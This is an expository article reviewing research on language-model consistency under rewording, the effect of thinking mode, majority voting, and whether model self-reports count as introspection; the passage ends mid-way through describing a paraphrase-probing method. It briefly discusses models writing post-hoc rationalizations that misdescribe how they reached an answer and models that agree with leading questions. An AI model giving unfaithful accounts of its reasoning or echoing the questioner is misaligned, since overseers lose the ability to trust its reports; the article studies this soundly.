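# Intermediate reasoning, consistency and introspection in language models

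## What consistency and introspection mean for a language model

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often give better answers when they write out some reasoning first. This is easy to check in arithmetic, where an answer is right or wrong. It is harder to tell how written reasoning affects two other things people want from these models, consistency and self-knowledge. A consistent model gives the same answer to the same question however it is worded. A model has self-knowledge if its statements about itself, such as "I am not sure of this" or "I would refuse that request", depend on something inside the model and don't only resemble what people write about themselves. Researchers have run many experiments on both, but the results are easy to misread because a stable answer, a true account of why the model gave it, and access to the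 model's own inner states are three separate things, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

### How a model's own text becomes its input

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, until the reply is complete. The simplest picking rule, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable token. Chen, Phang and colleagues (2023), in *Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs*, write it in essentially this form:

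yₜ = arg maxᵥ log p(v | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here c is the prompt, y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the tokens the model has already produced, and v runs over the vocabulary. Chatbots usually draw the next token at random instead, weighted by the probabilities. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how often less probable tokens come up.

The part of the formula to the right of the bar includes the model's own earlier tokens, which are input to the next step just as the user's words are. A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through a problem step by step before its final answer. It can help because the network takes those steps as input when it produces the answer. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The model first writes 1071 = 2×462 + 147, then 462 = 3×147 + 21, then 147 = 7×21 + 0. The number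 21 is then already in the text, and giving the answer is close to copying. Without the chain, the network has to get from the two original numbers to 21 without writing down any intermediate results.

A model's chain of thought may not have produced its answer. The model may have reached the answer in some other way and then written steps that lead to it, which is called *post-hoc rationalization*. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which the stated reasoning accurately describes what produced the answer.

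*Thinking mode* is a setting in which a model trained to reason writes a chain of thought in a separate part of its output before replying. In Anthropic's current models, the chain's length varies with the request, and the model may skip it on a simple one. Users never see the raw chain; at most, they see a summary written by a different model. On several recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, they also cannot switch thinking off. Both restrictions make it harder to study what the thinking does.

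### Four kinds of consistency

In a survey of research from 2019 to 2025, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, found no agreed definition of consistency, and some definitions that contradict each other. Four senses are worth keeping apart:

- *Repeat consistency* is giving the same answer when someone sends the same prompt again. A model that recommends surgery in one run and physiotherapy in the next, from identical words, lacks it.
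- *Paraphrase consistency* is giving the same answer to differently worded questions with the same meaning. "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "*Emma* is a novel by which author?" should both get Jane Austen.
- *Logical consistency* is giving answers to related questions that can all be true together. A model fails if it agrees that Ann is taller than Bo and Bo taller than Cy, and then denies that Ann is taller than Cy.
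- *Hypothetical consistency* is correctly saying what one would answer to a different prompt. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model names *Everything Everywhere All At Once* as the best movie of 2022. Asked what its response to that question would be, it should name the same film, and *Turning Red* would be a failure.

Repeat consistency is the easiest of these to measure. Under greedy decoding, the same prompt should produce the same tokens every time, so a perfect score reflects the decoding method and not how strongly the model favors its answer. Novikova and colleagues warn that a high temperature can inflate inconsistency by producing tokens that would normally be unlikely. Rewording the question is a harder test, and current models do badly on it even without random sampling. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports conflicting answers in up to 47% of paraphrase sets.

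*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) uses "logical consistency" more broadly, also requiring that a model not contradict a knowledge base. This makes accuracy part of consistency, although a model can be inaccurate without contradicting itself, for example by always naming Sydney as the capital of Australia and denying that Canberra is.

Chen and colleagues call a model self-consistent if p ~ q always implies g(p) ~ g(q), where g(p) is the model's greedy answer to prompt p and p ~ q means that p and q have the same meaning. They treat "what would your response to p be?" as a rewording of p, which makes hypothetical consistency a special case. This obscures the fact that the hypothetical question is about the model, whereas an ordinary paraphrase of a question about films is still about films. Even so, a model can pass the hypothetical test without any standing knowledge of itself,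 by working out its answer to p and reporting that. This is *self-simulation*, and it complicates almost every test of self-knowledge.

A model can be consistent without having self-knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model to answer every question about its feelings with "I feel nothing". The model gives this reply on every run and under every rewording, and its replies never contradict each other. It also correctly predicts that it would say "I feel nothing" if asked about its feelings. It would show all four kinds of consistency whether or not it felt anything, because training fixed the reply and no inner state can alter it. Real training can also influence self-reports in this way. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, point out that developers may reward self-reports that match their own beliefs about AI consciousness, and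 that training a romantic chatbot to appeal to its users could reward claims of emotion.

### Two senses of introspection

A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own states, dispositions or processing. Whether a self-report can come from introspection depends on what introspection is, and philosophers have not agreed on that even for humans. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), the process must usually, at a minimum, yield judgments only about one's own mind, and only about what is happening in it now or happened a moment ago. Learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror does not qualify. Many philosophers also require the process to be fairly direct and to detect a state that already existed.

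Others doubt that people have much of this. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers why they had chosen a pair of stockings. The position of the stockings on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers seemed unaware of this and denied it when asked about it. In studies of this kind, people's explanations closely matched the guesses of outside observers. On that evidence, people explain their own behaviour much as they explain a stranger's, by applying a theory of how people work. Nisbett and Wilson still thought that people know their attitudes and current sensations with near certainty, and lack access only to the causes.

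The lightweight sense of introspection for language models derives from these doubters' views. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause the report. Access to the state need not be direct or private. The definition still excludes many self-reports. For example, they asked Google's Gemini to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model cannot do. They attributed the whole account to mimicry of human writers, with no relevant causal link to what had happened inside the network. Their positive example is a model that infers its own sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it has just written, though whether reasoning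 from one's own text counts as introspection is disputed.

The demanding sense requires *privileged access*, a way of knowing about oneself that is more reliable than any available to an outsider with the same visible evidence. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) motivate this requirement with a thermometer example in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and on waking the person reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, so the lightweight definition is satisfied, but the person has not introspected, because anyone could have read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Their reason is mostly practical, since if a model's self-reports are no better than an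 outside evaluator's, one might as well use the evaluator. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of whether models notice changes to their internal activity, Lindsey finds this definition more compelling than the lightweight one, which would count a model as introspective even if it merely read its own transcript.

The main attraction of the demanding sense is that it suggests an experiment. Show a second model, the *outside reader*, the same text, and see whether the first model still describes itself better. Binder and colleagues ran a similar test, comparing how well a model predicts its own answers with how well another model predicts them. The comparison depends heavily on what the outside reader is allowed to do. If it can put the question to the first model, it gets an answer at least as accurate as that model's own prediction, using about as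 much computation. Self-simulation then gives no advantage. It looks like privileged access only if the outside reader has to work from the record of past behaviour.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that self-simulation can meet the privileged-access condition, but conclude that the condition is too weak for introspection in a strong sense. They argue that everything a model does is a computation over its hidden states, so depending on those states doesn't make a report introspective. Classifying a film review as positive also depends on hidden states, and it isn't considered introspection. They also require a second-order process that represents the model's states *as* states. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity passes a threshold could be very reliable without representing states in this way. This requirement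 seems right as a point about the concept, but it is hard to test because, by their own account, reports alone are not enough and evidence about the model's internal organization is ultimately needed.

In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova also objects to the lightweight sense. She argues that introspection needs a lasting subject, which a language model lacks, and that lightweight self-monitoring is common in systems that nobody thinks introspect. Her most concrete objection is that a person who feels pain cannot be wrong about *whose* pain it is, whereas a model judges from text that could just as well be about another system. Comșa and Shanahan concede part of this, since any model can receive another model's conversation history and continue as if it had written it. They therefore asked for the poem and the explanation in a single reply.

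### Consistency as a minimum test

When people ask each other "Are you in pain?", they mostly believe the answer. Perez and Long ask, for moral reasons, whether a model's answer could ever be evidence too. In 2023 they thought such answers were spurious, because models learn from text in which humans constantly report pains and wishes. They proposed training models on questions about themselves whose answers researchers can check, hoping the skill would carry over to questions nobody can check.

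Any such report has to be consistent. If a model answers no to "Can you feel pain?" and yes to "Are you able to feel pain?", neither answer is very reliable. The same is true if it contradicts itself across repeated samples from one prompt. Perez and Long would also ask leading questions in both directions, such as "You're conscious, right?" and "You're not conscious, right?", because a model that agrees with both is following the questioner.

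Failing the test undermines the model's reports, but passing it adds little support, since the model trained to say "I feel nothing" would also pass. Failing it also reveals nothing about the states themselves. Perez and Long imagine a parrot that utters both "I can feel pain" and "I cannot feel pain". The parrot plausibly can feel pain, but one would need evidence other than its utterances to tell.

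They add that a model's states and its reliability might both vary with context. Because its states might vary, the same model could give opposite reports when imitating a calculator and when writing a poem, and both could be correct. Reliability matters too, because if a user asks for truthfulness in one prompt and deceit in another, a contradiction between the two replies is no reason to reject the truthful one.

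Both points are fair, but taken too far they would excuse any contradiction, since the context always differs in some way. They are a better excuse when the prompts set up different characters than when one prompt says "can you" and the other "are you able to", which doesn't give the model a new role. So the test works best when only the wording changes and the role and instructions stay fixed. This is hard to arrange when the model writes out its reasoning, because two runs from the same prompt can produce different chains of thought, and the model then answers from different text in each run.

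### Why reasoning can spoil a test of introspection

A model could do well on questions about itself without introspecting, and Perez and Long name two sources of information it could use instead. One is outside data, such as documents that describe the model's architecture or abilities, which developers can try to filter out of the training text. The other is the model's own output. If asked how much it knows about a topic, a model could generate many answers on that topic, review them, and infer how competent it is. Perez and Long would rather have it judge from something like the number of facts it knows, so they suggest limiting the computation available before the answer, for instance by allowing less step-by-step thinking.

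The worry arises because whatever a model writes in its chain of thought becomes evidence that it, and in principle others, can read. Suppose a chain contains the line "My last three answers hedged a lot, so I am probably unsure", and the model then reports that it is unsure. The report may be true, and may even have the causal history that the lightweight sense requires, but someone else with the same transcript could have written it. Perez and Long allow an exception for some questions about internal processes, where they want the model to carry out or simulate the behaviour so that it can observe its states while doing so.

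Comșa and Shanahan, by contrast, see the hidden monologue of a thinking model as a natural place for introspection. If thinking mode made self-reports more accurate, they could count that as better introspection, while Perez and Long would suspect that the model had only read its own chain of thought. Giving the chain to an outside reader and comparing the reader's accuracy with the model's would largely settle any particular case. When a commercial model reveals only a summary of the chain, researchers outside the company cannot run this comparison properly, because the summary may leave out cues the model used.

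### What counts as answering without reasoning

All of these questions call for the same basic experiment, in which a model answers one set of questions with written reasoning and again without it. A *direct answer* is an answer with no written reasoning before it. Direct answers are harder to get than they might seem, because many models do not give one when asked.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, reviewed 20 published comparisons that measured a prompting method's benefit over a direct answer. In 16 of them, the model could still reason in its "direct" answer, because the experimenters had only asked for a bare answer, shown examples of bare answers, or posed the question. Ariel and colleagues call this a *requested* direct answer. In a *forced* direct answer, the experimenter writes the opening of the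 answer into the model's reply and cuts the model off a few words later (after 16 tokens in most of their tests).

One example is a school problem about dividing 10 by 2/3. When asked for the final answer without any working, a Qwen model wrote 84 tokens, starting with the rule that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal. When forced to answer, it put an unevaluated product in the answer box, which was scored as wrong. With an explicit chain of thought, it used 218 tokens and answered correctly.

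This was common among the 29 downloadable models they tested. Even when the prompt forbade showing working "under any circumstances", the models' replies exceeded 16 tokens a third of the time. Length overstates the problem somewhat, since some long replies only restated the question. But on the two mathematics benchmarks, about two thirds of the long replies contained a reasoning step. On competition mathematics, long requested answers were correct 38.0% of the time. Forced answers to the same questions were correct 17.7% of the time, and answers with a chain of thought 46.9%. So the long "direct" answers already included much of the accuracy gain from a chain of thought that the comparison was supposed to measure.

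The problem also affects strong models. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, was the most accurate in mathematics of the 36 models in the full study. A chain of thought improved its accuracy on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over requested answers and by 16.0 points over forced answers. Both calculations used the same questions and chain-of-thought answers, and only the comparison group differed. A rough calculation accounts for most of the gap. Suppose a model is as accurate in its long requested answers as with a chain of thought, and no more accurate in its short ones than when forced. The gain over requested answers should then be (1 − w) times the gain over forced ones, where w is the share of requested answers that run long. For this model w was 0.79, which predicts a gain of 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points.

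Switching off thinking mode does not reliably stop a model from reasoning in its reply. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, found visible reasoning in 99.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's replies to open-ended questions with thinking disabled. Across five models, strict instructions to give only the answer raised the share of bare answers to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. The form of the question made a large difference, with visible reasoning least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple choice, and most common on open-ended questions. An experiment that uses yes-or-no questions is therefore more likely to contain real direct answers than one that uses open-ended questions.

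Forcing a model's answer by starting its reply can change that answer, as Ariel and colleagues acknowledge, and it removes only the written reasoning, not whatever the network computes internally. It is also no longer possible with some of the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, both models always have thinking on and reject any request that begins their reply for them. At medium effort or above, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking in the company's tests.

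Ariel and colleagues measured accuracy, not consistency or self-reports, so their figures do not carry over directly, but the error probably runs in the same direction. Reasoning that leaks into the "direct" condition makes the two conditions more alike than intended, so a finding that reasoning made no difference is more suspect than a finding that it made a large one. The leak also varies between models. In about one in five pairs of models, forcing direct answers instead of requesting them reversed which model gained more from reasoning. A ranking of models by how much reasoning helps them may therefore partly reflect how well they follow an instruction not to reason.

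## The same question in different words, with thinking on and off

Kazem Faghih and colleagues at the University of Maryland reworded thousands of questions to test how much wording affects a model's answers. Their 2026 study, *Same Question, Different Answers*, found conflicting answers in up to 47% of paraphrase sets. The questions came from four benchmarks: SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts; TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions; GSM8K, which consists of school word problems; and MATH-500, which contains harder mathematics. They tested 13 models, four from OpenAI and nine smaller downloadable ones from the Llama and Qwen families, the newest dating from spring 2025.

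GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, following cues such as reordering the clauses or sounding casual. Faghih and colleagues discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining paraphrase asked for the same information as the original, and a smaller model checked that it and the original implied each other. Five people reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with these automatic checks 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

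The models answered with greedy decoding, so a changed answer could not be due to random sampling. Four of the 13 models also served as graders, marking the factual answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Mathematical answers were scored as either correct or incorrect.

### Counting changed answers

Suppose a model answers four questions, each in its original wording and in five paraphrases:

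| Question | Original | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| D | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The model gets two of the four originals right, which is 50%, and 10 of the 20 paraphrases, which is also 50%. Average accuracy stays flat because the loss on B cancels the gains on C and D. The measures that Faghih and colleagues use pick up the changes:

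- The *mismatch rate* is the share of questions where the grade on the original differs from the most common grade across the paraphrases. That happens on B and C, so it is 50%.
- The *flip rate* separates the two directions. Of the two questions the model first got right, it loses B, and of the two it first got wrong, it gains C. Both flip rates are 50%.
- The *non-determinism rate* is the share of questions that get at least two different grades. B, C and D do, so it is 75%.
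- The *reliability gap* is the share of questions the model gets right on at least one wording, minus the share it gets right on every wording. Here that is 100% minus 25%, or 75 points.

The real results look much like this. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, while mismatch rates reached 23%. The highest rate was for Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, which scored 16.9% both on the original questions and by majority vote over the paraphrases, but had mismatches on 89 of 385 questions (23.1%). The flip rates imply that about 22 went from right to wrong and another 22 from wrong to right. On the remaining 45 or so, the model switched between giving a wrong answer and giving none, so about half of the mismatches did not involve a correct answer.

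The reliability gap can be large even for a fairly good model. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of the original TruthfulQA questions correctly, but 85.7% in at least one wording and only 58.5% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues take the 85.7% as a sign of knowledge the model has but does not reliably retrieve, so they also tried letting models paraphrase a question before answering it. The gap depends on how many paraphrases are tried, though, because each extra wording gives the model another chance to get the question right or wrong at least once.

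A good part of the strongest models' apparent inconsistency probably came from paraphrases that changed the question. When GPT-5 also had to approve each GSM8K paraphrase, GPT-4.1-mini's mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 3.1% to 2.0%. The weakest model's rate stayed about the same (17.7% and 18.8%).

### Six model sizes, with and without thinking

The Qwen3 models can run with thinking on or off using the same weights, which makes them suitable for isolating the effect of reasoning. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Turning thinking off does not force a direct answer, so the models may still have written out some working in the "off" condition, especially in mathematics. Their mismatch rates, in percent, with thinking off and then on, were:

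| Size | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1 → 28.4 | 21.9 → 20.0 | 17.7 → 12.5 | 23.3 → 11.5 |
| 1.7B | 21.8 → 13.7 | 23.1 → 17.7 | 11.4 → 7.2 | 11.9 → 1.6 |
| 4B | 20.3 → 18.8 | 19.0 → 10.9 | 5.7 → 3.8 | 7.3 → 3.0 |
| 8B | 16.3 → 20.2 | 15.7 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 2.8 | 8.4 → 2.2 |
| 14B | 16.3 → 19.2 | 11.7 → 9.9 | 3.3 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 2.9 |
| 32B | 15.0 → 20.5 | 13.7 → 9.5 | 4.1 → 3.1 | 6.2 → 2.1 |

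In mathematics, thinking lowered the rate of inconsistency at every model size. Larger models were also more consistent, but thinking could partly make up for a smaller size. On MATH-500, the 1.7B model with thinking had a lower rate than the 32B model without it (1.6% against 6.2%), though the test used fewer than 150 questions, so the gap is about seven questions. Thinking helps less when a model is already consistent, as the 14B model was on GSM8K. The same may be true of moral judgments, since the five model families in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs with thinking on or off.

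On factual questions, thinking lowered mismatch on TruthfulQA at every model size but raised it on SimpleQA for four of the six models. Faghih and colleagues report that reasoning improves consistency on average across the benchmarks, but that average doesn't show the increases on SimpleQA. For the 0.6B model, the changes cancel almost exactly, leaving a mean mismatch rate of 18% with thinking on and off.

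I would not read the SimpleQA column as evidence about recall, however.

The Qwen3 models got at most 5% of these questions right, so nearly all the grades were "incorrect" or "not attempted". Two different wrong answers received the same grade, so the column mostly measures whether a model was consistent about guessing or declining. Without thinking, the 0.6B model declined to answer 90% of the original questions, which left little room for disagreement between grades. With thinking, it answered 61% incorrectly and declined 38%, and its mismatch rate tripled.

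*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) uses a more informative test of recall, which counts how many questions a model gets right in at least a given fraction of repeated samples. Thinking raised that count for six Gemini and GPT-5 models even when the fraction was high, so they recalled facts more dependably. Prompting Google's Gemma 3 models for a chain of thought increased the number of questions they got right occasionally but reduced the number they got right most of the time. Training a model to reason may therefore matter more for dependable recall than having it write out steps.

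The Qwen3 comparison may also understate how much thinking helps. Qwen's documentation warns against greedy decoding in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. Greedy decoding is also not fully deterministic in practice. Rounding depends on the order in which numbers are added, which varies with the hardware and with how many requests run together. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the output may then differ. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B's output for a fixed prompt changed from the 58th token onward when it ran in a batch of eight.

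Such differences can grow larger over long chains of thought. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models with greedy decoding on 12 hardware set-ups. On a small set of competition problems, the accuracy of one 7B reasoning model had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the set-ups, compared with 1.7 points for a 7B model not trained to reason. On MATH-500, the standard deviations were much closer, at 1.0 and 0.8 points. Some of the mismatch in thinking mode may therefore be unrelated to wording.

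### Do answers agree because more of them are right?

Reasoning could make a model less sensitive to wording. But it also makes the model right more often, and that alone produces agreement, because right answers to the same question match and wrong ones need not. Suppose a model gets a question right with probability a on each of two wordings, independently, and two wrong answers match with probability c. Then

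P(agreement) = a² + (1 − a)²c

If reasoning raises a from 0.6 to 0.9 and leaves c at 0.2, agreement rises from 0.39 to 0.81, even though two wrong answers are no more likely to match than before.

In school mathematics, thinking seems to have improved consistency only about as much as its effect on accuracy would predict. On GSM8K, Qwen3 0.6B with thinking was about as accurate as the 1.7B model without it (84.0% and 83.1%), and its mismatch rate was slightly higher (12.5% and 11.4%). The 1.7B model with thinking and the 4B model without it were also close in accuracy (90.5% and 90.8%), and again the thinking model had the higher mismatch rate (7.2% and 5.7%). This evidence is only suggestive, because the models in each pair differ in size and greedy decoding may have handicapped the thinking models.

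But higher accuracy does not always bring more agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs by students who had sampled GPT-4.1-mini 50 times per question, with and without a prompt to reason step by step. On GPQA, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 6.7 points, but the average share of samples that gave the model's most common answer went from 80% to 79%. Among questions where at least 80% of samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 39% of the time without the prompt and 28% with it. A model can give the same wrong answer consistently, and reasoning can replace it with the right one without making the model more consistent. With only three wrong options, wrong answers also match fairly often by chance, which weakens the link between accuracy and agreement.

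### Agreement among wrong answers

Looking only at wrong answers would separate the two explanations better. An experimenter could run the same model in both modes, keep the questions it gets wrong in both, and measure how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If reasoning stabilizes answers directly, wrong answers should match more often with thinking on. If reasoning makes answers more consistent only by making them more accurate, the match rate should be the same in both modes. The match rate expected by chance depends on the question format. It is close to zero for open numerical answers. For four-option questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which compares errors across different models, uses a baseline of one third.

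The GSM8K results allow a rough estimate of how often two wrong answers matched. Faghih and colleagues report how often two wordings of a question received different grades and how often they received different numbers. Subtracting the first rate from the second gives the share of pairs in which both answers were wrong and unequal. For Qwen3 0.6B without thinking, both answers were wrong in about 30% of all pairs and both wrong and unequal in 19%, so the answers matched in about 37% of the pairs where both were wrong. With thinking, they matched in about 56% of such pairs.

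That may not be a direct effect, because the 1.7B model without thinking was about as accurate and had a rate of about 52%. A more accurate model gets different questions wrong, and these may be the ones with a single tempting mistake or an error in the answer key. Wrong answers to such questions match more often with or without thinking, so the comparison needs to use the same questions in both modes.

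*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) comes closest to the right experiment. It tests models at two sizes with and without a reasoning chain, keeping the weights, prompt and sampling settings fixed. Across five benchmarks and 74,944 samples, two independently drawn wrong answers to the same problem coincide more often when the model reasons. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) also found wrong samples more concentrated on one answer in reasoning-oriented models, but it compared different models. Neither study tested paraphrases. If the same holds across them, reasoning adds consistency beyond what accuracy explains, but part of that added consistency comes from repeating the same mistake.

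*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports a result in the opposite direction. Akimitsu gave 38 models 60 graduate economics problems, with and without an irrelevant passage, and ran each version five times at temperature zero. The passage cut accuracy by 11 points in models that reason by default and by 14 points in models with no reasoning mode. Consistency, scored from 0 to 1, fell by 0.015 in the reasoning models and rose by about 0.017 in the others. Akimitsu concludes that the passage diverts models without reasoning to one answer that they repeat, while reasoning models vary their answers. The shifts are small, only five models had no reasoning mode, and the score combines consistency on right and wrong answers, so the same-weights comparison is stronger evidence.

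### Repeated runs of the same brainteaser

A model's answers can also vary when the wording stays the same. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight Claude and GPT models on 100 questions that are easy for people but contain a trap, such as whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters away to get one's boat repaired. It compares accuracy over all runs with the share of questions a model got right on every run. The paper describes ten runs per question, but its totals of 300 answers per model imply three, which would make it easier to get a question right on every run.

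| Model | Accuracy | Right on every run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 74.0% | 64.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 80.3% | 74.0% | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 16.3 |

Thinking raised accuracy by about three points in both models that Tang tested in both modes. For Opus, the share of questions it got right on every run rose by the same amount. For GPT-5.4, thinking added ten right answers but only one question that it got right every time, so most of its gain came on questions it still sometimes got wrong. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in reliability, as Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 with thinking were about equally accurate, but Haiku was right on every run for six fewer questions.

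Thinking lowered accuracy in some categories. GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on questions that invite a common misconception about physics and 13.3 points on questions with nested negations. Opus lost 20 points on questions that depend on the scope of a word, such as "exactly" as opposed to "at least". Tang attributes such losses to overthinking, in which the model's first intuition is right but deliberation leads it to a wrong answer. The evidence for this is thin because each category has only five questions, each run three times. The largest drop therefore amounts to four answers out of 15, and Opus's drop to three, which could come from a single question that it always got right without thinking and always got wrong with it. GPT-5.4 also gained 13.3 points on the scope questions, where Opus lost 20.

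## Questions and statements that a model writes for itself

In thinking mode, the model's training determines what it writes before answering. Researchers have also designed procedures that make a model write texts such as several solutions to one problem, new wordings of a question, or reasons for opposite answers. In many of these procedures, an ordinary computer program then compares the texts and picks the final answer. This can make the answers much more consistent without changing the model.

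### Voting over several chains of thought

The simplest procedure is a majority vote. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 chains of thought per question and kept the answer that most chains reached:

answer = arg maxₐ Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here aᵢ is the answer from chain i, and 1(aᵢ = a) is one if that answer is a and zero otherwise. On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5%, with one greedy chain, to 74.4%. Voting is meant to work because correct chains reach the same answer by different routes, while mistaken chains give different answers. In one problem, Henry stops 20 miles into a 60-mile bike trip and again 15 miles before the end. The greedy chain put the stops 40 miles apart, but two sampled chains found the right distance, 25 miles, in different ways.

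Majority voting makes a system's answers more consistent, whether or not they are correct. Suppose 60% of a model's chains end in answer A and 40% in answer B. Two single chains agree 52% of the time. Two majority votes, each over 41 chains, agree about 83% of the time, because A wins about 90% of such votes. If B is correct, a single chain is right 40% of the time and a majority vote only about 10% of the time.

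Taking a majority vote among a model's samples often lowers accuracy on individual hard questions. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for each of 198 difficult GPQA questions from two small models without a thinking mode. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, by about three and four points respectively, because accuracy improved greatly on a few questions. The percentages count drops of any size, so they make voting look worse than it is overall. Agreement was also a poor guide to correctness. On the questions where Llama's samples agreed most, the majority answer was right 28.6% of the time, barely better than guessing among four options. Wang and colleagues had found a strong correlation between agreement and accuracy, but they tested models on school arithmetic.

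Voting has less room to improve accuracy when the model reasons well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared models with thinking off and on, using the same weights. The models got fewer than half of their samples right on 37% of questions with thinking off and on 14% with it on. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples added 3.5 points for models that did not reason and 1.1 points for models that did, which was about a quarter of the possible improvement in both groups.

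More reasoning from the same model rarely corrects a wrong majority vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition problems. A vote over 16 responses was right 78.4% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 responses in only 43% of cases. Ma and Zhang then drew eight more responses and replaced the vote's answer if enough of them agreed on a different answer. When they required seven of the eight to agree, no answer changed. They also had each model write eight programs to solve the problem, and ran them. Requiring six programs to agree corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answer wrong. Running the code may have helped in a way that more text could not, but the experiment did not isolate execution as the cause.

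### Paraphrasing the question before answering it

Voting does not change the wording of the question. Since models often answer one wording correctly and another incorrectly, *Same Question, Different Answers* also tested whether a model does better if it rewords the question first. The prompt told the model to write several paraphrases, use them to understand what the user wanted, and give one final answer. It also told the model to say so if it did not know.

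On a subset of SimpleQA, the share of correct answers rose with self-paraphrasing for six of seven models. But for most of them, the share of wrong answers rose by much more, because the models declined fewer questions. The last column below shows correct answers as a share of all attempted answers. All figures are percentages, first without and then with self-paraphrasing.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct among attempted |
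|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8 | 50.0 → 50.2 | 44.1 → 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4 | 25.5 → 18.9 | 45.0 → 49.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 → 12.3 | 39.5 → 68.2 | 18.9 → 15.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 4.0 → 5.8 | 39.2 → 54.0 | 9.3 → 9.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 1.0 → 2.0 | 3.7 → 10.8 | 21.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 → 1.1 | 2.4 → 21.8 | 17.2 → 4.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0 | 48.3 → 76.3 | 5.3 → 5.0 |

Qwen3 8B attempted an additional 29.3% of the questions, but its correct answers rose by only 1.3 points. It gained about one correct answer for every 23 extra attempts, which is close to its previous success rate. A model that had only become more willing to guess would produce the same result. GPT-4.1 gives the best evidence of a real benefit, since its correct answers rose by 2.4 points with almost no increase in wrong ones. GPT-4o was the only model to give fewer correct answers, but its accuracy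 on the questions it attempted improved most because it declined to answer more questions.

Faghih and colleagues interpret the gains as recovered knowledge. For most of these models, I doubt it.

Any extra text before the answer might make a model less likely to decline, so it would help to add a control in which the model copies the question several times instead of rewording it. The experiment also didn't measure whether answers became more stable under rewording.

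### Checking an answer against other wordings

Paraphrases may be more useful for checking an answer than for producing one. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, use them in both ways, in a method called paraphrastic probing:

1. The model paraphrases the question, then solves the original with one greedy chain of thought.
2. The program puts each paraphrase in front of that same chain and looks for tokens the model would now have chosen differently. It selects the one with the largest difference in probability.
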